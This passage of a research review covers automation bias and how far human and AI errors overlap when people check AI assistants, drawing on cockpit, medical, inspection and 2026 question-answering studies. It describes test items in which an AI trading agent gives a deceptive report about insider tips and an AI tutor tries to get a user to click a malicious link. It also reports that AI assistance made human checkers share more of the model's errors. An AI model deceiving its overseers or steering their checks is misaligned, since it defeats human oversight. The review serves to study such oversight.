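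It is less clear whether aids that do more of the work cause more of these errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to handle ice on the wings or the tail. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Their performance dropped more with the aid that recommended actions.

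By contrast, in a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, people whose aid would carry out the repair unless they vetoed it spent more time checking the diagnosis. This may be because the fixed veto period gave them more time. Manzey and colleagues tested three aids with different levels of automation on 56 engineering students and found over-reliance at every level. It is therefore unclear whether an assistant that only reports the pump's pressure is safer than one that also tells the technician to go ahead.

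### Automating the steps themselves

Some studies measured mainly the benefits. Myers reports that a simulator study by Boeing found 46% fewer errors with an electronic checklist than with paper, but the manufacturer did not publish the study or details of its method. In another study he describes, 20 Boeing 747 crew members answered questions about twice as fast with electronic documents and got about 1.3 times as many right. Their tasks were looking up information and calculating performance, which are only part of following a procedure.

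In a more recent experiment at Delft University of Technology, the checklist also moved the switches. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) compared the team's design with a copy of the Boeing 787's checklist. Twelve airline pilots each used one of the two designs in an electrical failure and a hydraulic failure.

With the Delft design, the pilot presses a button and the computer works through the sensed items while a bar shows its progress. The short list omits the steps that the computer carries out, but the pilot can open the full list. The computer doesn't carry out open-loop items, irreversible actions, steps involving guarded switches or steps on which both pilots have to agree, which is one way of marking the high-stakes steps in advance.

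Pilots with the automated checklist finished 31% sooner in the electrical failure and 42% sooner in the hydraulic one. Their workload and awareness of the situation were about the same as with the Boeing design. They liked the new display, but it gave them too little feedback about the automation.

The time saved is large enough to matter in an emergency, but part of it could come from differences between the two groups of six pilots. Those with the automated checklist were on average nine years younger and had about a third fewer flying hours. Each pilot also worked alone and didn't have to fly the aircraft.

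Linskens and colleagues didn't study complacency or automation bias, which is the main limit of their experiment as evidence about joint checking. The experiment shows that pilots can save time when a checklist does the steps for them, but not whether they would notice if the computer moved the wrong switch. They would have fewer chances to notice than with the 787 checklist, because the completed step isn't in front of them and they haven't reached for the switch themselves.

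### When the sensors are wrong

The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their gauges were always right, so they could catch the aid's errors by checking the gauges. In real equipment, a faulty sensor, such as the stuck gauge on the pump, can mislead both the operator and the computer.

Aircraft carry several sensors for important measurements, and the computer rejects a reading that disagrees with the others. This works if the sensors fail one at a time. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, point out that ice or volcanic ash can disable several at once, and that the computer can reject a good sensor when two bad ones agree. In documented cases, all three sensors for the wing's angle to the airflow failed with exactly the same value. The computer then passes the false value to the automation and the pilots' displays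 as valid. A green line on a checklist depends on the same process, so it can also be wrong.

Adding another sensor of the same type would not help much, since the same ice would reach it. Pilots can do better by comparing different kinds of evidence. If two airspeed readings disagree, they can use the aircraft's pitch and engine power to judge which is believable. Opening the drain slightly provides the same kind of check at the pump.

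In a series of simulator experiments completed between 2016 and 2019, Etherington and colleagues tried to make such comparisons easier. They gave crews shortened electronic checklists and a diagram of how data flowed through the aircraft. The diagram showed valid data in green, invalid data in amber, and the systems that depended on the data. This helps when the computer has detected that a source has failed. If the computer had accepted a false value, the diagram would presumably still show it in green.

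At one point in the experiments, most of the pilots also departed from a correct checklist because they didn't understand a step. A checklist can detect that a pilot has not done a step, but a pilot who doesn't see the reason for it may decide that the checklist is wrong. Operators are supposed to challenge a mistaken assistant, so they need to know enough about the purpose of each step to tell whether the checklist is wrong or they have misunderstood it.

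### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear plants face the same design choices. Their operators use written emergency procedures to handle serious disturbances, and computerised versions can display the steps and, in some designs, read the plant's instruments. *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) gave the US nuclear regulator guidance for reviewing such systems, based on a survey of their features and the research on them. It doesn't measure how often a crew catches an error made by the procedure system.

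Measuring that would require an experiment in which the computerised procedure is wrong but the control panel is correct. A search found no published control-room experiment of this kind, although some may exist in laboratory reports. It also found no simulator study from 2025 or 2026 in which a crew carried out a procedure with a language-model assistant.

The older results apply only partly to assistants built on language models. An electronic checklist from 1990 could turn a line green or amber, and pilots could learn exactly which items it sensed. A language model can explain its reasoning, answer questions and make confident statements about a valve it has no data on. Its explanation might give a technician something to check, or it might persuade her that checking is unnecessary.

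## Experiments on people who receive wrong AI advice

The automated aids in the simulator studies checked switches and gauges against a list. Newer experiments test whether people catch mistakes by an AI that reads scans, estimates risks or suggests diagnoses. Most of these experiments are in medicine, where researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to a case whose correct answer they know, then count how many doctors accept it.

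A person can accept wrong AI advice because she defers to it despite having seen evidence against it, because she looks at the evidence without taking it in, or because she skips part of the check. Many researchers recorded only her answer, which is equally wrong in each case. To tell these mechanisms apart, they would also have needed to record what she looked at, for how long, or what she thought of the advice.

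### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. In fact the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

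| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong.

The table compares people's performance after right and wrong AI suggestions, but it does not compare either with their performance without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, for example, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The 60-point difference is therefore larger than the harm from wrong suggestions, unless the right ones did not help.

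Because the system was simulated, the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but not how they would respond to a real product's mistakes. A real system might fail mostly on blurred or unusual images, where the radiologist is unsure too, or it might make errors so odd that anyone would spot them. The readings also had no consequences for patients.

Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than doctors would meet with a system in clinical use, so the table can't be used to estimate how often radiologists are misled in practice. Wrong suggestions would be rarer there, but radiologists might follow each one more readily, because someone who hasn't seen a bad suggestion for a month has less reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one every three or four cases.

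### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

An AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

These are omission errors. The AI had missed every one of these cancers, so any that the reader also missed was a joint miss. On those median figures, the rate of joint misses rose from 29% when the readers worked unaided to 61% when the same readers used the AI. The readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that they searched the image differently rather than searching it normally and then deferring to the AI. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with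 AI errors.

AI support can still improve screening overall. A Swedish trial randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. An AI can make people less accurate on the cases it gets wrong and still improve their overall results, as the cockpit aid did in Skitka's experiment.

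### Experience and training

In two smaller experiments, experience gave more protection against wrong AI advice than it did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was right in one version and wrong in the other. The early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost equally well with right and wrong estimates (90.7% and 89.3%).

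Some of the early-stage residents' errors were dangerous. In the cancer cases, a falsely low risk estimate cut their rate of correct decisions from 92% to 48%, though each percentage comes from only 25 answers.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which an AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but 23% with it. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

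Experience protected these readers but not the radiologists with the mammograms. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the numbers are small, but the tasks also differed. Someone who has finished a breast-imaging rotation can tell that a written description of a cancer doesn't fit a low risk estimate. Choosing the exact category for a real mammogram is a finer judgement, which a suggestion can sway more easily. If this explanation is right, a technician's twenty years of experience will protect her from wrong advice when she can tell the answer for herself, but much less on equipment she finds ambiguous.

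Training people about AI is different from training them in the task. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, to receive a language model's suggestions either unaltered or with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. According to Sánchez, those with the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately.

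The course therefore didn't fully protect them. It may still have helped, as a similar explanation did in Skitka's experiment, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Over-reliance can be hard to detect in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received one, and did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that the doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's text. The result is reassuring about routine cases, but nobody planted errors in the assessments, and such a comparison would be very unlikely to reveal a doctor who followed one bad suggestion in a hundred.

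### Deferring to a prediction

Morey, Rayo and Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant viewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that each patient was heading for an emergency. They worked under four conditions: no AI, an AI prediction given as a percentage, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the notes.

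More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. A drop that large would make sense for a measure such as the gap between people's concern for emergency patients and their concern for stable ones, which turns negative when they worry more about the stable patients. It can't refer to the share of correct answers, which can't fall below zero.

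The patient's data stayed on the screen, and the highlighted data sometimes didn't support the AI's prediction. Participants largely ignored the highlights and followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. This is a commission error, and participants seem to have deferred to the AI. But the concern ratings can't show whether they considered the contrary data and rejected it or stopped reading once they saw the bar. Nearly all the participants were students, so the effect may be a different size in working nurses.

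Dusunceli Atman and colleagues have clearer evidence of deferring, because their residents read a short text in which the findings were hard to overlook, and also rated their confidence in each AI estimate. The early-stage residents' median confidence was 4 out of 5 for correct estimates and 3 for wrong ones. They seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates but still made the wrong decision more than half the time. The advanced residents rated the wrong estimates 1. Deferring isn't always foolish, since a trainee who can't judge the case has little else to go on, and outside an experiment the estimate would usually be right.

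People also defer to other people. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by human experts but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice in that study made diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it carried. Replacing the assistant with a human colleague would not remove this problem.

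### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked whether people put in less effort when a machine has already done the same check. Psychologists call it social loafing when a person works less hard on a task shared with another person than on the same task alone.

The 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person uncovered and for how long. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, the robot left five defects unmarked.

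The students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects and missed 15%, while those who worked with the robot found 3.30 and missed 34%.

The two groups worked equally hard by every other measure. Both uncovered roughly 90% of each board and took about the same time, starting at 19 seconds an image and speeding up to 11. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students with the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they uncovered. The experiment therefore supports the explanation that people look without attending, as Manzey and colleagues had seen in their life-support simulator, rather than that they do less.

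The evidence is only suggestive. The published p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about .07. The rarity of unmarked defects may also explain part of the difference, because people tend to miss rare targets more often in a search. Unmarked defects were common for the students who worked alone, since nothing was marked, but the students with the robot encountered none until the last quarter.

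The robot was useful despite the lapse in attention. Students who worked alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and so missed around 19. The robot marked 91. If the students who worked with it left its correct marks in place, each student and the robot together missed only 1.7 defects on average. That is roughly twice the 0.8 or so they would have missed if the students had stayed as alert as those working alone.

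People do sometimes check less when they work with a human partner. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who could see that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who checked alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a later study of human double checks, reports that in past studies people did not reduce their effort with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can make people work harder. People may therefore check an AI assistant less the more reliable it is.

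There is less evidence that people reduce their effort when they work with machines than when they work with other people. When people filled gift bags alongside a robot in a laboratory, they tended to report less effort but filled as many bags as before. Cymek and colleagues note that people may hide loafing in a laboratory, where they assume that someone is watching.

### When objecting takes extra work

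In the circuit-board task, correcting the robot took one click. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested what happens when a correction takes more effort. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers had to accept each figure or mark it as incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right value for any figure they rejected.

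Workers who had to type made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the workers' backgrounds. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject figures without changing how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones.

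This supports the explanation that people put in less effort, but at a later stage than in the chemical checks. The workers may have examined the table as carefully as anyone else and then accepted a doubtful figure to avoid the typing. Equal accuracy is little reassurance in a joint check if a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection. A plant that makes technicians fill in a form whenever they reject the assistant's reading should expect them to reject fewer readings, including wrong ones.

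Beck and colleagues paid workers £1.95 for the task and offered half of them a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The offer had no meaningful effect. A larger bonus might have worked, since this one was small and most people could expect not to win it. The researchers also suggest that the workers were already doing their best and that some errors were too hard to catch.

The results by type of error fit this explanation. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke a rule for valid values, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. People who can match a valve tag with a list may also miss that the list describes the wrong isolation for the job.

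Workers with a low opinion of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism helped partly because four of the seven scored tables contained an error. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, most of the figures that an equally sceptical person rejects will be correct.

### Neglecting good advice

People also let errors through when they ignore correct advice, and some of the best evidence on AI advice is about this failure. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave more than 225 radiologists an AI that estimates how likely a disease is from a chest X-ray. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. But on average, having the AI made no difference to their accuracy. Moehring discussed the results with Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI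 Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but by less than its accuracy justified, which the researchers call AI neglect. In a separate experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged the value of their own readings roughly correctly but undervalued the AI's.

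Physicians using a language model may fail in a similar way. Goh and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement.

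In a joint check, under-reliance can leave an error uncorrected even though the assistant detected it. If the technician at the pump overrules a correct warning about pump B's valve, the result is the same as if the assistant had given no warning.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

The radiologists made a second mistake, correlation neglect. The AI's estimate was based on the same X-ray they were reading, but they treated it as if it came from separate evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, likewise attributes the radiologists' failure to benefit to the two errors together.

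This can make an accurate reader worse. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a radiologist who has studied the X-ray puts this patient's chance at 30%. The AI also reports 30%. If it has picked up only what she had already seen, she should stay at 30%. The image has raised the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of nearly 4. But if she treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by that factor again and arrives at 62%. She now thinks the patient probably has pneumonia, although neither she nor the AI had found good evidence of it.

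AI neglect reduces the error, but if she gives the AI's evidence only half its weight, her estimate is still too high, at 46%. If the AI had instead been nearly certain that the lungs were clear, counting the evidence twice would have moved her closer to an answer that was almost certainly right.

The experiment showed the same pattern. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly when it was confident that a disease was absent. When the AI was uncertain, they were less accurate than without it.

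These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while most of those in the mammogram experiment accepted its wrong advice. The two results are compatible, partly because the chest X-ray AI gave a probability and the simulated system gave a single category, which is easier to adopt whole. The more basic reason is that a person who moves partway towards every suggestion moves too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. Telling her to trust the assistant more corrects the first error but worsens the second, and telling her to trust it less does the reverse. She needs a way to recognise which suggestions are wrong, and an assistant that reads the same image gives her little help.

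## Measurements of how far human and AI errors overlap

Measuring how often an operator and an assistant go wrong together requires scoring people and AI models on the same items and counting the ones that both get wrong. Three studies did this in 2026, all using question-answering or forecasting tasks rather than steps of a procedure. Their counts of wrong answers also include more than missed errors, because rejecting a safe plan is as wrong as accepting a dangerous one.

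### Both wrong on 22% of questions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. In the study, 416 online raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message is deceptive, or which statements about a culture are true. Each question went to a committee of three people who answered without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The main AI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

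The committees were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13.0% of the questions (0.375 × 0.347). Both were actually wrong on 22.0%.

| | Measured | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| Only the committee right | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Both right | 49.8% | 40.8% |

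When the committee was wrong, Sonnet was also wrong 59% of the time. These figures give a phi of 0.39. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, phi was 0.41, the value used in the pump example.

An ideal chooser, who picked the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, would reach 78.0% accuracy. In the remaining 22.0% of cases, both were wrong, so no rule that chooses between their answers could find the right one. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. Like any rule that reacts to disagreement, it can't help when both have given the same wrong answer.

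Even the 78.0% is an upper limit, because a real chooser doesn't know who is right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Although they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing still did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than using the better party alone. One reason is that the AI was often wrong with full confidence. On 39 unsafe household tasks that the committee had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked.

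### Overlap on different kinds of question

A single phi for all eight sets of questions hides large differences between them. The published accuracies on the test questions are enough to calculate it for each set separately. In the four smaller sets, it ran from about −0.06, on just 58 questions about bias and fairness, to about 0.37. The table gives the four larger sets:

| Question | Committee wrong | Sonnet wrong | Both wrong | If independent | Phi |
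|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the robot do this household task? | 15.3% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.56 |
| Which cultural statements are true? | 29.0% | 27.2% | 16.3% | 7.9% | 0.42 |
| Is this AI message deceptive? | 53.1% | 53.4% | 38.5% | 28.4% | 0.41 |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 53.9% | 46.6% | 29.6% | 25.1% | 0.18 |

The household tasks are the closest of the four to checking a procedure, and they have the highest error overlap. The committee was right on 85% of them and Sonnet on 78%, but both were wrong on the same task three and a half times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

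On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the human committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. If the robot stopped whenever either checker objected, adding the committees to Sonnet would therefore have stopped 48 more unsafe tasks, but also 15 safe ones. Adding Sonnet to the committees would have stopped two more unsafe tasks. Phi is the same in both cases, so a plant also needs to know how many of each party's errors the other catches.

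In another part of the test, raters and models judged reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that the committees missed, but it also flagged 31 honest ones that the committees had correctly cleared. An assistant like this would add some protection there, but it would raise about eight false alarms for every extra deception it caught.

Faulty answer keys could account for some of the overlap. If a key is wrong and the human and the AI both give the correct answer, the item counts as a shared error. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose keys they judged at least 90% accurate, which still allows up to one key in ten to be wrong. If one key in twenty were wrong in this way, more than two fifths of the shared errors on household tasks would really be correct answers. One key, which Shi and colleagues call debatable, requires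 a robot to refuse to "slice the potato without guidance".

Some raters may also have had outside help. The instructions for the household tasks prohibited it, but Shi and colleagues found no rule about web searches in the other instructions they inspected, and nobody knows how many raters searched the web. Any rater who consulted an AI would have made the human answers look more like the model's.

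### How assistance increased the overlap

Shi and colleagues also had raters answer the same questions with two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. The raters saw the answers in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

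Neither method changed overall accuracy much. On the questions that the model got wrong, however, the committees did far worse with help than without it. The last column follows from the published accuracies:

| | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 27.6% |
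| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 28.6% |

The committees made up for this on questions the model got right, where their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. A plant that measured only overall accuracy would see almost no change, although its operators had become much less useful as a check on the assistant. On these figures, phi rose from 0.39 to about 0.62 with Sonnet's help and from 0.41 to about 0.68 with Gemini's. With help, people's errors overlapped with the model's about as much as the two models' errors overlapped with each other, for which phi was 0.60 on the test questions.

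The committees also missed more dangerous errors when they had help. Without help, they accepted about 10% of the unsafe household plans that were described in detail. They accepted 19% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 15% with Gemini's subtasks.

Showing people Sonnet's alternative answers did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive messages and 16% on questions about preferred replies. The raters hadn't seen Sonnet's ranking, so they couldn't have been following it. The arguments for the wrong answers may have been more convincing, or the questions may have been hard for both people and Sonnet.

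In one case, the trading agent told its manager about the insider tips but claimed not to have acted on them directly. All three unassisted raters called the report honest, which matched the answer key. All three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, though with less confidence. They seem to have deferred to Sonnet despite their doubts, like the early-stage radiology residents, but a reader might reasonably find Sonnet's answer more convincing than the key's.

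On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers. In one comparison of two replies, all the subtask answers supported the wrong reply except one, which was that the two replies shared most of their text. All three raters who had Gemini's help chose the wrong reply, after one to six minutes. Raters without help chose the right one in under a minute and a half. An operator who spends longer on a check is not necessarily thinking independently.

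Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. For the household tasks, only 11 people gave all the unassisted answers, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted groups, so a few unusually careful raters could have noticeably changed the results.

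On two sets of questions, the models also had web search when they answered alone but not when they assisted the raters. A question counted as one "the model got wrong" if the model got it wrong alone, so its advice to the raters may have been different. Assistance is still the most likely explanation for the fall, because the fall appeared with both methods and randomised experiments have found the same effect, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

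### When people are much less accurate than the AI

In May, some of the same researchers had published *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which compared about 420 online raters with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions included graduate-level science and long reading passages. The raters got 49.9% right, compared with 68.9% for the AI, and they were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items.

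The errors did not necessarily overlap more than in the October study. If the 8.9% applies to the same questions as the two accuracies, both parties were wrong on about 22% of them, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent, which gives a phi of about 0.29. People corrected few of the AI's errors mainly because the people themselves were wrong half the time. An operator who knows much less than the assistant will seldom correct it, even if their errors are only weakly related.

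Xu and colleagues allowed their raters to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some of the "unassisted" answers may therefore have come partly from an AI, which would raise the measured overlap.

The researchers then selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed raters its two most likely answers. When the AI's own answer was wrong, raters adopted one of the two suggestions 61.0% of the time. About a fifth of these adopted answers were right, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

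Unlike in the October study, people's accuracy on questions that the AI got wrong did not fall. It rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that could be due to chance, while their accuracy on questions that the AI got right rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. The results of the two studies may differ because people without help had answered fewer than one in five of the questions that the AI got wrong correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

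Xu and colleagues also tested a version of the subtask method on detecting deception, and it never produced the right answer in 17 test conversations. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the problem into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that decides what the operator should check can cause both of them to miss the same error, even if they answer every question correctly. At the pump, this would happen if the assistant asked about the lock, the tag and the pressure but not about which pump the work order named.

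Xu and colleagues found that people and the AI had different strengths in some areas. For example, people noticed attempts to coax personal details out of a user, while the AI noticed suspicious links and code. For the October study, Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for a model that assigned each question to a person or an AI. Assigning questions this way did no better than using the AI for every question. Patterns of overlap found in one set of tasks may not apply to another, so a plant can't assume that its technicians will catch the kinds of error that people caught elsewhere.

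### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Phi counts only whether each party is right or wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers can also measure whether the errors are similar in size and direction. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors in forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The ordinary correlation coefficient between human and AI errors, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

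The 0.963 correlation probably overstates how alike the forecasters were. Two people who answer "50%" to every yes-or-no question have perfectly correlated errors, because both are off by the same amount each time. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted. The average squared error was also strangely large for probabilities. It was 0.514 for people, while answering "50%" every time would give 0.25. The lower figure for the social science experiments seems more reliable.

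Byun and Wilder also worked out when a person can safely use an AI whose quality she doesn't know. She wants a rule that gives some weight to the AI's forecast and is sure to beat ignoring it. Let δ be the lowest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ the highest she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's. Let s be the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If errors follow bell curves, such a rule exists only when

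γ < δ × s

If half the variation in her forecasts is noise, δ has to be more than twice γ, and if only a tenth is noise, more than ten times γ. A good forecaster therefore needs a much better AI, or one whose errors have less in common with hers. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any AI she knows is at least slightly informative is enough. The condition is strict because she doesn't know the AI's quality. If she knew exactly how its forecasts related to hers and to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them.

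The researchers tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing the prompt. They report that the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, although their results table lists only ten combinations. In that case, they told the model to argue against the obvious answer when predicting the social science experiments, and the correlation fell from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the calibrated human forecasts reduced the squared error of the human forecasts by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

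On ForecastBench, the same prompt lowered the correlation only to 0.498, and asking the model to predict and correct human errors raised it to 0.995. Telling the pump assistant to look for what the technician might have missed is easy to try, but the plant would have to measure whether it worked.

### Adding a second AI

Having a second AI check the first would cost a plant less than a second technician, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both had got wrong, so that accurate models wouldn't count as similar just because both are usually right. The errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models.

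Matching wrong answers are worse for a joint check than differing ones, because a disagreement would at least show that something needed attention. The finding about accuracy also suggests that better models may not solve the problem for plants. Faulty answer keys may partly explain that finding, though, because as two models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be questions where both are right and the key is wrong.

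In the October study, Gemini and the unassisted committees were almost equally accurate on the test questions, with 64.9% and 64.6% right. But Gemini was right on only 24% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while the committees were right on 37%. In each of the eight sets, people also correctly answered some questions that both models had missed.

In the pump example, suppose the assistant misses 10% of errors and the plant adds a second AI that also misses 10%. If they failed independently, 1% of errors would get past both, but with a phi of 0.60, 6.4% would. The second AI would then catch about a third of the errors the assistant misses, compared with nine tenths if they failed independently. Using a person instead of the second AI would lower the share that gets past both to 4.7%, if the person also missed 10% and had a phi of 0.41 with the assistant. These phi values come from checkers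 that were wrong about a third of the time, so they could be quite different for more accurate ones.

### Measuring overlap on procedure steps

None of these four works compares a person carrying out a procedure with an assistant watching the same steps. Their raters judged a finished text, while an operator who closes the wrong valve has to notice her own mistake. She may be less likely to notice it than a rater would be, because the belief that led her to the wrong valve also makes that valve look right. If the assistant doesn't share that belief, its misses could overlap with hers less than these figures suggest. They could overlap more if it accepts her report or reads the same worn valve tag.

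A first estimate might come from existing data from the EgoErrorVQA test, in which people and models judged the same clips of steps. Comparing their answers clip by clip would give a phi for procedural errors, but only for people watching the steps, not for the operators performing them.

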